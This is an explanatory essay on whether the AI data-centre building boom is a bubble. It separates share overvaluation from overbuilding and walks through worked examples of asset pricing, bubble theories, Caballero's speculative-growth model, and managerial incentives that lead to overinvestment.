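# Is the AI infrastructure boom a bubble? Overvaluation, overbuilding and short-term incentives

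## The AI building boom and the two claims behind the word bubble

Investment in US data centres, the buildings that house large numbers of computers, tripled in the three years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. Artificial intelligence needs these buildings because training a model on huge amounts of data, and then running it for customers, takes thousands of specialised chips, which need cooling and a great deal of electricity. In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta plan to spend as much as $740 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, which is known as capital spending, or capex.

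Many people call the AI building boom a bubble. Some mean that shares in AI companies cost more than the companies will ever earn for their owners. Others mean that companies are building more data centres than customers will pay to use. The two claims are often made together, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Incentives are another reason to keep them separate. A site developer who sells their stake before any servers are switched on can profit from a data centre that never earns back its cost, even if everyone involved judges the technology correctly.

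### Who supplies, who builds and who rents

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), traces AI through the national accounts. It divides the industry into firms that sell hardware, firms that own data centres and rent out computing, and firms that develop AI models. A finer division is more useful for judging a bubble, because some parts of the industry get paid earlier than others.

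Chips come first. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design them, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture most of them, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. The few companies that compete at the main stages earn high margins.

Cloud companies buy the servers, put them in data centres and rent out the computing, by the hour or under longer contracts with a minimum spend. The largest are known as hyperscalers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold about 65% of the world market. Meta runs data centres on a similar scale but mainly for its own apps, and some lists of hyperscalers include Oracle. Demand at this layer already exists. Google Cloud's revenue, for example, rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

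Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI chips in the same way. They usually borrow heavily to buy the chips, and they have no advertising or software business to support them in a bad year.

Site developers secure land, permits and power, and then sell the site, lease it or build on it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computers, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power equipment. A campus that size draws about as much electricity as 170,000 US households use. A developer or an investment fund often owns the building and leases it to a hyperscaler for many years. Banks and nonbank lenders are willing to finance the building because the hyperscaler has good credit.

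AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell access to them by monthly subscription or by the amount of text processed. Google and Meta do this work in-house. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing from cloud companies, so they rely on the hyperscalers' credit as well as their machines. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the largest AI developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits.

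The users are firms and individuals, and Google says its Gemini app alone has reached a billion of them. Users ultimately have to pay for the rest, through subscriptions, cloud bills or the advertisements they look at. But suppliers can be paid before that money comes in. Nvidia collects when it ships a chip, and a developer can collect when it hands over a site, while the cloud company that bought the chip needs years of rent to learn whether the purchase was worthwhile.

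### How much money, and how much of it is AI

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion. In January, the four companies' plans totaled about $640 billion. The technology site Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, so planned spending for 2026 is more than three-quarters higher. Press totals differ mostly because they cover different companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, arrives at $828 billion by including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

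US output is very roughly $32 trillion a year, so $740 billion is a little over 2% of it. That ratio is loose because the four companies also build abroad and because it leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and the developers. Van Nieuwerburgh counts projects in the United States, whoever pays for them, and estimates $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. On his figures, that would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms took. His March 2026 draft put the share at 2.8%. The newer estimate assumes that builders finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, so it will change again if developers drop many of the planned sites.

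McKinsey found, however, that total productive investment in the US stayed flat as a share of GDP in the three years after ChatGPT's release, because investment outside technology, software and research fell. So if there is overinvestment, it is in one kind of asset. The boom also adds less to US growth than one would expect from the headline spending, since much of the hardware is imported.

AI very likely accounts for most of the $740 billion and for most of the increase since 2025, but the companies do not publish a split, so nobody outside them can give a reliable figure. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion in the third quarter went into technical infrastructure to support AI, with about 65% of the infrastructure money going to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres. Amazon says only that a "majority" of its spending is for AWS,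 which took $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion that quarter, and AWS still sells plenty of ordinary storage and web hosting. Meta attributed the growth in its 2026 spending to its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and to its core business, without giving the share of each. Carpinelli and colleagues thought in January 2026 that conventional services probably still brought in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue.

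### What an asset is worth

The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth to someone who keeps it for good: its expected future cash payments, discounted for time and risk. If the asset should pay C₁ next year, C₂ the year after and so on, and investors require a yearly return r for holding something that risky, then

F = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …

Take a share that should pay $10 every year for ever, with r at 10%. The sum comes to 10/0.10, or $100. Overvaluation is a price above that. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the relation in the form that economists commonly use:

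P = F + B

Here P is the price and B is the bubble component, the part of the price that the expected payments do not support. If the share trades at $130, B is $30.

One sort of buyer pays $130 because they overestimate the payments, believing they will be $13 a year, and plans to keep the share. The price is too high, but this buyer isn't relying on anyone else to pay more. Another sort knows the payments will be $10 but buys anyway, expecting to sell. To earn 10% on $130, this buyer needs $13 within the year, with $10 from the payment and $3 from reselling at $133. F is still $100, so B has to grow from $30 to $33, and by another 10% the year after. Only the second case is a bubble in the strict sense, meaning overvaluation sustained by the expectation of selling to someone else at a higher price. Wang and Chen use the word more loosely, for any part of a price that plausible cash flows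 cannot justify.

In P = F + B, only P can be observed directly. Suppose the same share trades at $125. An analyst who thinks 8% is the right return for the risk values it at 10/0.08 = $125 and sees no bubble. So does an analyst who keeps the 10% return but expects the payments to grow by 2% a year. Someone who requires 10% and expects no growth finds B = $25. Wang and Chen draw on the economist Eugene Fama's general point that any test of whether prices are right is also a test of the tester's model of returns. This problem is particularly bad for AI companies because most of their expected payments are years away.

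### What a project is worth

Net present value applies the same arithmetic to something a company might build. It is the discounted value of the cash the project should bring in, minus what it costs to build. For example, a small hall of AI servers might cost $100 million today. After electricity and other running costs, it should earn $30 million a year for four years, after which the chips would be worthless. The company's cost of capital, meaning the return its lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere for similar risk, is 10%.

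The first year's $30 million is worth 30/1.1, or $27.3 million, today. The next three years' rents are worth $24.8 million, $22.5 million and $20.5 million. The total is $95.1 million, so the net present value is minus $4.9 million. The hall takes in $120 million for an outlay of $100 million, so its accounts will show a profit over the four years. It is still overinvestment, because the expected returns do not cover the full cost, including the cost of capital, and the backers would have done better putting their money elsewhere.

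If the chips also earn $30 million in a fifth year, that adds $18.6 million in today's money, and the net present value turns positive, at $13.7 million. The only change is how long the chips stay useful. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and much of the argument about payback is over whether numbers like that are right.

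Whether a project is overinvestment depends on what its builders could reasonably expect at the start. A data hall with a net present value of $13.7 million loses money if its tenant goes bankrupt, but that may be bad luck. Similarly, a jump in rents can make a hall very profitable even if it should never have been built.

### Four combinations

Overvaluation means that the price of a claim is too high for the payments behind it. Overinvestment means that an asset costs too much for the returns it should bring. Either, both or neither can occur. The companies in the table are invented, and "the hall" refers to the four-year version above.

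| | Overvalued | Not overvalued |
|---|---|---|
| **Overbuilt** | A neocloud with no debt and no other assets builds ten copies of the hall. They cost $1 billion and are worth $951 million. Its shares trade at $2 billion in total because buyers count on reselling them. | A cloud company worth $500 billion builds the same ten halls because its managers fear losing customers to a rival. Investors see the mistake, and the company's market value slips by $49 million, just what the halls lose. |
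| **Not overbuilt** | A chip designer owns no factories and builds nothing it doesn't need. Its future profits are worth $50 billion today. Its shares trade at $80 billion. | A developer builds one hall after a reliable tenant signs for five years at $30 million a year. The net present value is positive, and the developer's shares trade at what the payments are worth. |

Talk of a bubble tends to miss cases like the cloud company in the top right. Its shareholders pay a fair price and nobody is hoping to sell to a greater fool, but $49 million has still been wasted. Someone looking only at share prices would not see the waste.

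In practice, overvaluation and overbuilding are linked. An overvalued company can raise money cheaply by selling shares, which makes it easier to start poor projects. In *Financing the AI boom*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expect AI firms to fund more of the building with debt. They argue that the boom will last only if those firms meet high earnings expectations. If earnings fell far short, share prices would fall and money for new data centres would become more expensive. Even so, the three economists judge the risks to the wider economy and financial system to be moderate.

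### What a crash, or a useful product, can prove

On 30 October 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributed the fall partly to worry over AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The fall may have been the start of a bubble bursting, but a price also falls when fundamental value falls. If investors decide that the payments from the $10-a-year share in the earlier example are riskier than they had thought, and require a return of 12.5% instead of 10%, the share's fundamental value drops from $100 to $80, a 20% loss that involves no bubble.

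The same is true of longer swings. Wang and Chen describe a model by the financial economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors learn only gradually how productive a new technology is. Share prices in the model surge and later drop, as they would in a bubble, even though investors make sensible use of what they know at each date. A bubble can also end without a crash, if earnings grow until they support the price. Whether prices fall therefore doesn't settle whether there was a bubble. That requires separate evidence that the earlier price was not justified by what investors could reasonably expect.

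A useful technology doesn't rule out a bubble in its suppliers' shares either. Suppose an AI tool saves its customers $1 billion a year, and five companies sell equally good versions. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the tool. The customers keep the $1 billion, the sellers earn nothing beyond their costs, and shares in the sellers are worth very little however good the product is. Wang and Chen argue that AI's productivity gains may go to customers in this way, so a supplier's share price can be too high even if the technology does all that its makers promised. Their main precedent is internet shares in the late 1990s.

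### One industry, several answers

Wang and Chen examine the industry layer by layer and conclude that, as of May 2026, AI is a "real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics".

Chipmakers' valuations have the firmest support. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres, and its customers are easy to identify. The risk is that investors treat a shortage as permanent, when a few buyers account for most of the demand and some may have ordered twice to secure delivery. Cloud companies have lasting customers and strong finances, but they may build defensively to keep up with rivals and earn little on the investment. Scarce grid connections support prices for data centres and power, but owners may still be repaying debt after the equipment has lost its value. Companies that develop AI models are growing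 fast, but they have heavy computing costs, and outsiders often cannot see the share terms of private firms. Wang and Chen expect the widest spread between winners and losers among application companies, which build products on other firms' models. They see the clearest signs of a bubble in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, speculative data-centre projects and anything whose price depends mainly on distant productivity gains.

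Their worry about cloud companies is almost entirely about overinvestment, and their worry about model developers is mostly about overvaluation. Speculative data-centre projects raise both concerns. This breakdown seems more useful than a single yes or no for the whole industry.

This layer-by-layer assessment is also a judgement. The paper is a qualitative review with no new estimates, and it lists the idea that bubble signs are stronger in some layers than in others among the hypotheses for a later study to test. The layers are also hard to judge separately because they are one another's customers. Nvidia's business rests on real revenue rather than just a story, but most of that revenue is other companies' capital spending. Wang and Chen warn that demand may be circular, so the chip layer's strength depends partly on the layers they find weaker. If the buyers cannot earn back what they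 spend, they will order less, and chipmakers will lose some of what now counts as fundamental support.

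## How a share price can rise above value

A buyer who pays $130 for a share worth $100 needs someone else to pay $133 a year later. It isn't obvious why anyone would, since anyone who knows the share is worth $100 has the same reason to refuse. Economists have several explanations, including some in which traders make mistakes and others in which everyone reasons correctly but the price still ends up too high.

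### Buying to sell to the next optimist

Suppose half the traders in a share think it is worth $120, the other half think $80, and its true value is $100. If the pessimists can sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, their sales offset the optimists' purchases and the disagreement alone doesn't raise the price. But if nobody can sell short, the most a pessimist can do is own no shares. The optimists then set the price, and it ends up above $100 unless they want a large discount for carrying all the risk. Edward Miller made this argument in 1977. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero uses it as a step towards a stronger result in his 2026 lecture slides, *Bubbles and Speculation*.

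In Miller's case, nobody pays more than they think the share is worth. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978), the same people can trade repeatedly, so they may pay more than that because they can resell the share. The paper defines speculation as being willing to pay more for a share because of the chance to resell it.

In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each year. The two traders, Ada and Ben, each stand for a large group of like-minded investors with enough money to buy every share. Both think the chance of a payment next year depends only on whether the share paid this year, but they disagree about the odds. Both value a dollar next year at 75 cents today, a very steep discount that keeps the numbers small.

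| This year's payment | Ada's odds of $1 next year | Ben's odds of $1 next year | Worth to Ada if she must keep it | Worth to Ben if he must keep it | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/3 | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

To keep the share for good, Ben would pay $1.45 after a blank year and $1.91 after a payment, in both cases more than Ada would. But after a blank year, Ada is more hopeful than Ben about the next payment. She can buy at $1.45, wait for the first payment, collect the $1 and sell to Ben for $1.91, because a payment makes him optimistic. By her odds, that plan is worth $1.75 today, so competition within Ada's group drives the price after a blank year up to at least $1.75.

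After a payment, Ben can now hold the share until the next blank year and sell it to Ada for $1.75, when he would value it at only $1.45. This raises the share's value to him from $1.91 to about $2.03. Ada can then sell to him at that higher price, so she will pay more too. Each round adds less than the one before, and the price settles at $1.85 after a blank year and $2.08 after a payment. At $1.85, Ada is paying 38% more than she would if she had to keep the share, and 27% more than Ben would if he had to keep it.

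This is a bubble in the strict sense, and each trader knows exactly what the other believes. It depends on two assumptions, which readers can vary in QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles*, which reproduces the example in code. If both traders can sell short freely, or if neither can afford all the shares, whoever is more pessimistic at the time sets the price. The price then falls to $1 in both states, less than either trader would pay to keep the share. A company can also end such a bubble by issuing enough new shares to use up the optimists' money.

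The no-short-selling assumption seems to fit a private AI developer better than Nvidia, whose shares anyone with a brokerage account can bet against. But private shares are also harder to resell, which weakens the part of the mechanism that depends on resale.

Slight optimism can raise a share's price a lot when buyers expect to resell. In another example from Caballero's slides, each year brings new optimists who think a share's payments are about to rise slightly and stay there. If the share pays $10 a year and the required return is 10%, optimists who expect a 2% rise would pay $102 to keep it for good. Because they expect to sell to next year's optimists, who will expect another 2% on top, the price is $127.50.

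Harrison and Kreps assume that Ada and Ben disagree and that neither ever learns from the payments. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), explain where the disagreement comes from. Two groups see the same news, but each overrates the accuracy of a different part of it, so fresh news keeps changing which group is more hopeful. A buyer pays for the payments and for the option to sell when the other group becomes more hopeful. That option is worth more when opinions swing more, so high prices should come with heavy trading, which researchers can look for in addition to the price. In their model, a small tax on trades cuts trading sharply but barely shrinks the bubble.

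### A bubble without disagreement

Traders can also agree about every future payment and still pay too much. If everyone expects the extra $30 in the price of the $130 share to keep growing by 10% a year, each holder earns the return they require. Economists call this a rational bubble because nobody is making a mistake. The extra $30 has to grow at the required rate of return because it brings no dividends. It reaches $78 after ten years and about $3,500 after fifty, while the fundamental value stays at $100. If the bubble has a one-in-ten chance of bursting each year, it has to grow by 22% in each year it survives to make up for the risk.

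A rational bubble can't have a known last date. If trading stops in year fifty, nobody pays the extra in year fifty, so nobody pays it in year forty-nine, and so on back to today. Harrison and Kreps point out that such a bubble could be added to their resale price, but only if trading goes on for ever. Ada's premium can exist even when the end date is known, as long as there is still time to resell.

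A rational bubble that grows faster than the economy will also eventually exceed the savings of everyone who might buy it. So a bubble can last only if the required return doesn't permanently exceed the economy's growth rate. In the textbook case, which Caballero's slides trace to Paul Samuelson and Jean Tirole, young people save for old age by investing in capital that returns, say, 2%, or by buying a useless object from the old. If incomes grow by 3% a year, the object's price can rise by 3% a year for ever, and everyone is better off holding it than building more capital.

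This fits the AI boom badly. Investors presumably require a return on AI shares above the economy's growth rate. In the textbook case, a bubble also reduces investment by drawing money away from building, but AI share prices and data-centre spending have risen together. Caballero notes that in models with limits on borrowing, a bubble can instead raise investment, because a company with overpriced assets can borrow more against them.

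### Informed traders who wait

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why professional traders who know that a share is overpriced may wait to sell it. In their model, carried-away investors at some point start pushing the price up faster than the share's value grows. Informed traders find this out one after another, and none of them knows how many others already know. No single trader has enough money to burst the bubble, so the price falls only when enough of them have sold.

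Suppose the news spreads evenly among traders over twelve months, and the price collapses once half have sold. The bubble lasts six months if each trader sells on hearing the news, and ten if each waits four months.

A trader who knows a share is overpriced can still profit by holding it for a while. Suppose the price is rising by 2% a month, other investments earn 0.5%, and a crash would take 20% off the price. Holding for another month earns an extra 1.5% but risks losing 20%, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a crash that month is below 7.5%. A trader who has just learned that the share is overpriced may be one of the first to know, in which case the crash is probably some way off. Months later a crash is more likely, and the trader sells.

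After twelve months every informed trader knows the share is overpriced, but only the first to hear can be sure that all the others know. The last to hear thinks they may have been the first, and that others may not know yet. A public event that they all notice together can therefore set off a crash, even if they learn little from it. Abreu and Brunnermeier take the carried-away investors as given, so they explain why a bubble lasts but not how it starts.

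Borrowing can push an asset's price above its value even if no one resells it. In a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (2000), also in Caballero's slides, investors buy with bank loans and the bank can't see what they buy. Ignoring interest, an asset that is equally likely to pay $150 or $50 is worth $100. An investor with no money of their own can borrow $140 to buy it, keep $10 if it pays $150, and default if it pays $50. The bank bears the loss, so the investor can profit from the purchase at any price below $150. The overpricing is larger when the payments are more uncertain.

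### What a rise and fall can't settle

Anyone who uses these theories to call AI shares overpriced faces the joint-hypothesis problem. Eugene Fama objected that a test of prices also tests the tester's model of returns.

Yearly returns on shares typically differ from their average by about 20 percentage points, so even a hundred years of data gives the average only to within about two points either way. That margin matters because a share whose payments grow by 5% a year is worth 33 times next year's payment to investors who require 8%, and 50 times to investors who require 7%. Atkeson, Perri and Heathcote (2026), in *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices*, find a similar limit for the whole market. Whether one attributes price movements to expected payments or to expected returns depends almost entirely on how one forecasts returns, and a century of annual data can't settle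 how much expected returns vary over very long periods.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi make the objection concrete. They start from a finding in earlier work on the Nasdaq, that uncertainty about growth can itself raise a share's price. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors require a return of 10%. If they are sure that payments will grow by 4% a year for ever, the share is worth $16.67. If they think growth will be either 1% or 7%, with equal odds, it is worth $22.22, the average of its value at 1% growth ($11.11) and at 7% growth ($33.33). Average growth is the same, but the price is a third higher. If growth turns out to be 1%, the price halves, even though $22.22 was a reasonable price given what investors knew when they paid it.

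*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) adds a second force. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return to bear the risk. Good news raises expected profits, and prices climb. But the same news makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which would make the risk impossible to diversify away. Investors then require a higher return, and prices fall even though the technology has succeeded. This looks like a bubble in hindsight because people pick out the technologies that did well enough to spread, but investors at the time couldn't have predicted the fall.

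None of this shows that AI shares are fairly priced, since the joint-hypothesis problem makes it just as hard to show that there is no bubble. The theories do differ in other ways. Scheinkman and Xiong's theory requires hard-to-short shares, heavy trading and buyers who plan to sell, while Pástor and Veronesi's requires none of these. Researchers can also ask buyers what they expect, or run a laboratory market where the fundamental value is known because the researchers set the payments.

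### A mistake that leaves capital behind

All these theories take the asset's payments as given. But high prices encourage companies to build, and what they build changes later payments. In the June version of *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2026) argues that prices can be too high and then fall, yet still leave the economy with a permanently larger stock of capital.

His model has two kinds of capital. People work with conventional capital, such as machines and offices, while AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does tasks that people used to do. Normally each extra machine earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI capital adds to the effective workforce, so for a while the return on capital stops falling. It starts falling again when data, computing power or companies' ability to reorganise limits what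 AI can do.

Meanwhile income moves from workers, who spend everything they earn, to capital owners, who save more as they get richer. In a steady state, with the economy at rest, the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is the rate they would require if they didn't value wealth for its own sake, and θ is how much they do. More capital makes owners richer, richer owners save more, and the interest rate falls, which makes it cheaper to hold even more capital. Caballero calls this the funding feedback.

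The price in the model is q, the market value of installed capital divided by what it would cost to replace. Building speeds up when q rises. At one value, written q̄, companies build just enough to replace what wears out. The economy is at rest when q equals q̄ and a unit of capital earns exactly what it costs to carry:

r(K) = q̄ × [δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K)]

Here K is the capital stock, r(K) is what a unit of it earns in a year, and δ is the share that wears out each year. Without AI, both sides fall as K grows and are equal at only one value of K. With AI, the left side stays flat over some range of K while the right side keeps falling, so they can be equal at three values of K.

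Caballero's numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data. Solving the equation with them gives a low state with a capital stock of about 1.15 and an interest rate of 3.0%, and a high state with a stock of about 1.51 and a rate of 2.6%. The third solution, at about 1.28, is the dividing point between them.

An economy in the low state can't get to the high one if investors price capital correctly. A high price today is justified only if returns are good at every later date, and with so little capital in place, they would fall short at some point. The move therefore requires investors to overestimate the return on capital by at least a few tenths of a percentage point. They then bid up q, and companies build. With the illustrative numbers, the capital stock is steady when q is 1.13. If optimism held q at 1.18, the stock would grow by about 1.6% a year and pass the threshold for reaching the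 high state after six or seven years.

Over the same years, the belief fades as investors see that the extra return isn't arriving and revise their estimate. If they learn at a rate that halves the belief in four years, halving it again takes another eight. Less optimism is needed as the stock grows, and none is needed beyond the watershed.

If the belief ends before the capital stock passes the watershed, the price drops suddenly. Companies then replace only some of their data centres and machines as they wear out, and over the years the stock shrinks back to 1.15. If the belief lasts until the stock has passed the watershed, the price still has to fall, because q equals q̄ in every steady state, but it falls gradually while the stock keeps growing to 1.51. Share prices fall in both cases, so an observer can't tell from a fall alone which one has happened.

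Capital owners pay for the transition. In the example, where q is 1.18, they would have to cut their own spending by about 60% at the start to fund the construction, and they never get the extra return they expected. Workers' share of income falls once AI capital starts doing their tasks, but their wages never drop below the starting level and end up higher if the economy reaches the high state.

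In the June abstract, Caballero calls the overvaluation a price bubble. He uses the term more loosely than its strict sense, because the investors in his model share one belief, overestimate the returns, and don't buy in order to sell to someone more optimistic.

### From a rational boom to a mistaken one

Six months earlier, in the December 2025 version, Caballero had argued instead that investors who make no mistake about returns can take the economy to the high state. Everyone becomes confident at once, prices jump, companies build, interest rates fall, and the outcome justifies the prices. He wrote that high valuations were "not a symptom of irrational exuberance". The danger was that investors would stop believing in the boom. Prices would then fall, building would stop and the pessimists would turn out right, even with no bad news about AI. In his May 2026 abstract, he still described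 the boom as rational but fragile.

The June version of Caballero's model no longer has the rational path. The boom now requires an overvaluation, and it ends as investors learn. One likely reason for the change is that the December version used a shortcut for how much owners spend, accurate only near one level of wealth, while the June version works out their best choice at every level. But Caballero also changed the illustrative numbers, including how strongly building responds to prices, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which change removed the rational path.

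The June result depends on a condition about where the price path to the high state begins, which Caballero checks only for his numerical example. His July 2026 revision derives the condition from broader assumptions about how prices and capital move, but he still verifies those assumptions numerically. The July version can also be read as treating the optimism as a reasonable guess about a new technology that turned out badly. On that reading, what the June version treats as a mistake is close to the bad luck in Pástor and Veronesi's account, and shares need not have been overvalued given what investors could know.

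### What has to hold for the capital to last

The argument depends mostly on the funding feedback. If θ is zero, so that owners don't save more as they get richer, there is normally only one steady state, and the economy returns to it after a boom. To support the feedback, Caballero cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found in 2025 that long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI model releases. He takes this as a sign that investors expect lower interest rates in an economy with more AI. Andrews and Farboodi themselves suggested that investors might be expecting slower growth in consumption, or think extreme outcomes less likely. Caballero also acknowledges in his slides that large government deficits would compete for the savings that are supposed to bring rates down.

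With the June numbers, the two steady states can coexist only within a narrow range of productivity. If the economy's overall productivity were about 1.6% higher, the low state would disappear, because AI capital would earn enough for investors to build it without overvaluing it. If productivity were about 2.5% lower, the high state would disappear, and whatever the boom built would eventually wear away. In the July revision, the high state is more robust when there is more room to put AI to work, but the upper limit of the range does not change.

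How long the capital lasts matters just as much. In the June example, all capital wears out at 5% a year. The high state disappears at about 5.2%, and above roughly 7.4% no amount of room for AI brings it back. Alphabet assumes its servers last six years, which works out at about 17% a year. The mechanism could still apply to AI, since more productive capital could withstand a higher rate of wear, but it is much more plausible for power lines and buildings than for chips.

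Investors in the model also treat today's estimate of the extra return as permanent, even though they keep revising it. If they foresaw their revisions, they would presumably bid less and build less. In the July revision, Caballero proves that if investors learn faster than a certain speed, no starting level of optimism is enough to win the race, because the price required would leave capital owners with nothing to live on.

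An early correction does little harm in the model, partly because the model has no loans that could default and no job losses. Neoclouds and many site developers do borrow, so a premature correction in the real economy could do much more harm than leaving some data centres unreplaced. The model also has one representative owner, who shares in the gains from everything built. A real company pays the full cost of its own data centre and collects almost none of the benefit from lower interest rates, so it can lose money on a project that helps move the economy to the high state.

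## How short horizons and races produce overbuilding

In Caballero's model, companies build too much because investors overestimate what capital will earn. But a company can also build too much even when investors price its shares correctly. Its managers may care more about the share price over the next year than about what a data centre earns over its life. Or the company may be in a race, where each company's spending makes sense for that company but not for the industry.

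### Managers who care about today's share price

Managers often have good reason to care about the share price long before a project pays off. They may own shares that they can sell next year, or fear a takeover if the price drops. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) shows that this concern can lead them to waste money even when investors understand what they are doing.

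Suppose a company can raise this year's profit by $1 by putting off maintenance, which will then cost $1.30 next year. If investors require a return of 10%, that $1.30 is worth $1.18 today, so the delay loses 18 cents. Investors can't see the delay, but they know that about half of any surprise in profits usually lasts, so an extra $1 this year leads them to expect an extra 50 cents every year, which is worth $5. A manager who puts 10% of the weight on today's share price and 90% on long-run value gains 50 cents from the higher price and loses about 16 cents from the waste, and so puts off the maintenance.

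Investors know that managers do this, so they subtract $1 from the reported profit before they value the shares, and the price is right. But if a manager stopped, reported profit would be $1 lower, and investors would still subtract $1 and conclude that the business had weakened. Managers therefore keep giving up 18 cents to avoid making the business look weaker than it is.

Stein's model, in which short-term pressure leads managers to cut long-term projects to raise current profit, doesn't obviously apply to data centres. A company that spends $100 million on servers with a six-year useful life charges only about $17 million against the first year's profit, but it has to charge most research salaries at once. A manager who needs a good quarter would probably cut staff before servers.

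### Spending as a signal

Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, found that managers who care about today's share price invest too little when investors can't see how much the company is investing. The same managers invest too much when investors can see the amount but not how well it is invested.

Suppose a company's projects are either strong or ordinary, and its managers know which but investors don't. If it spends I billion dollars, strong projects bring in 14√I billion in today's money and ordinary ones bring in 12√I billion.

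| The company spends | Net present value if its projects are strong | Net present value if they are ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | $48 billion | $36 billion |
| $49 billion | $49 billion | $35 billion |
| $81 billion | $45 billion | $27 billion |

The company should spend $49 billion if its projects are strong and $36 billion if they are ordinary. But suppose its managers care equally about today's share price and long-run value. If an ordinary company spends $49 billion and investors mistake it for a strong one, its share price reflects gains of $49 billion while its projects add only $35 billion. The average is $42 billion, which is more than the $36 billion it would gain by spending $36 billion. So ordinary companies would copy strong ones, and investors could not tell from a $49 billion budget which kind of company they were looking at.

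A strong company can set itself apart only by spending more than an ordinary one would be willing to match. If an ordinary company spent $81 billion to pass for strong, investors would value it at $45 billion, but it would really be worth $27 billion. The average is $36 billion, no more than it would get by being honest. The strong company therefore spends $81 billion, and investors can tell the two apart and price both correctly. But the strong company has spent $32 billion more than it should have, and the extra spending brings in only $28 billion.

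If investors couldn't see the spending, the same managers would spend too little. Suppose everyone knows that the projects are ordinary, but investors can't tell money saved on projects from money earned by the rest of the business. Each dollar held back then adds a dollar to the cash investors see, while managers give the lost future returns only half weight. They cut spending until the last dollar spent brings in two dollars, which happens at $9 billion instead of $36 billion.

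The AI boom looks more like the case in which investors can see spending. Hyperscalers announce their capital budgets every quarter but don't publish what AI earns on the money. Still, spending works as a signal only if a bigger budget raises the share price, and investors don't reliably react that way. Worry over AI spending contributed to the sell-off on 30 October 2026. The explanation also requires managers to care about the current share price. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so outside shareholders can't remove him after a bad year. That makes the explanation less convincing for Meta than for a company whose chief executive they can replace.

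### Copying rivals

Managers who want to look like good judges may also ignore what they know, as David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein show in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990).

Suppose two chief executives, Carla and Dev, must each decide whether to build data centres. Each is equally likely to be a good judge or a poor one, and nobody, including them, knows which. A good judge's research gives the right answer three times in four, while a poor judge's is no better than a coin toss. Good judges rely on the same evidence, so two good judges always reach the same conclusion. Carla goes first and builds. Dev's research points against building.

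With one finding for and one against, AI is as likely to pay off as not. The table shows the probability shareholders will later assign to Dev being a good judge if they assume he followed his own research.

| | AI pays off | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Dev builds too | 64% | 50% |
| Dev holds back | 17% | 50% |

Building is the safer choice for Dev's reputation. If he and Carla are wrong together, shareholders reason that the same bad evidence could have misled two good judges. If he holds back and is wrong alone, he looks like a poor judge. Even being right alone doesn't help him, because disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is a poor judge.

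So Dev builds regardless of what his research shows. If shareholders work out that he would have copied Carla anyway, they learn nothing about him and leave his rating at 50%, which is still better than the 33% he would average by holding back.

Both companies have now built based on Carla's research alone, and a third chief executive watching them may mistake their agreement for strong evidence. But if Carla had held back, Dev would have too, even if there were good reasons to build. Copying can explain why companies' plans move together, but not why the plans are large.

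### Shareholders who want short-term managers

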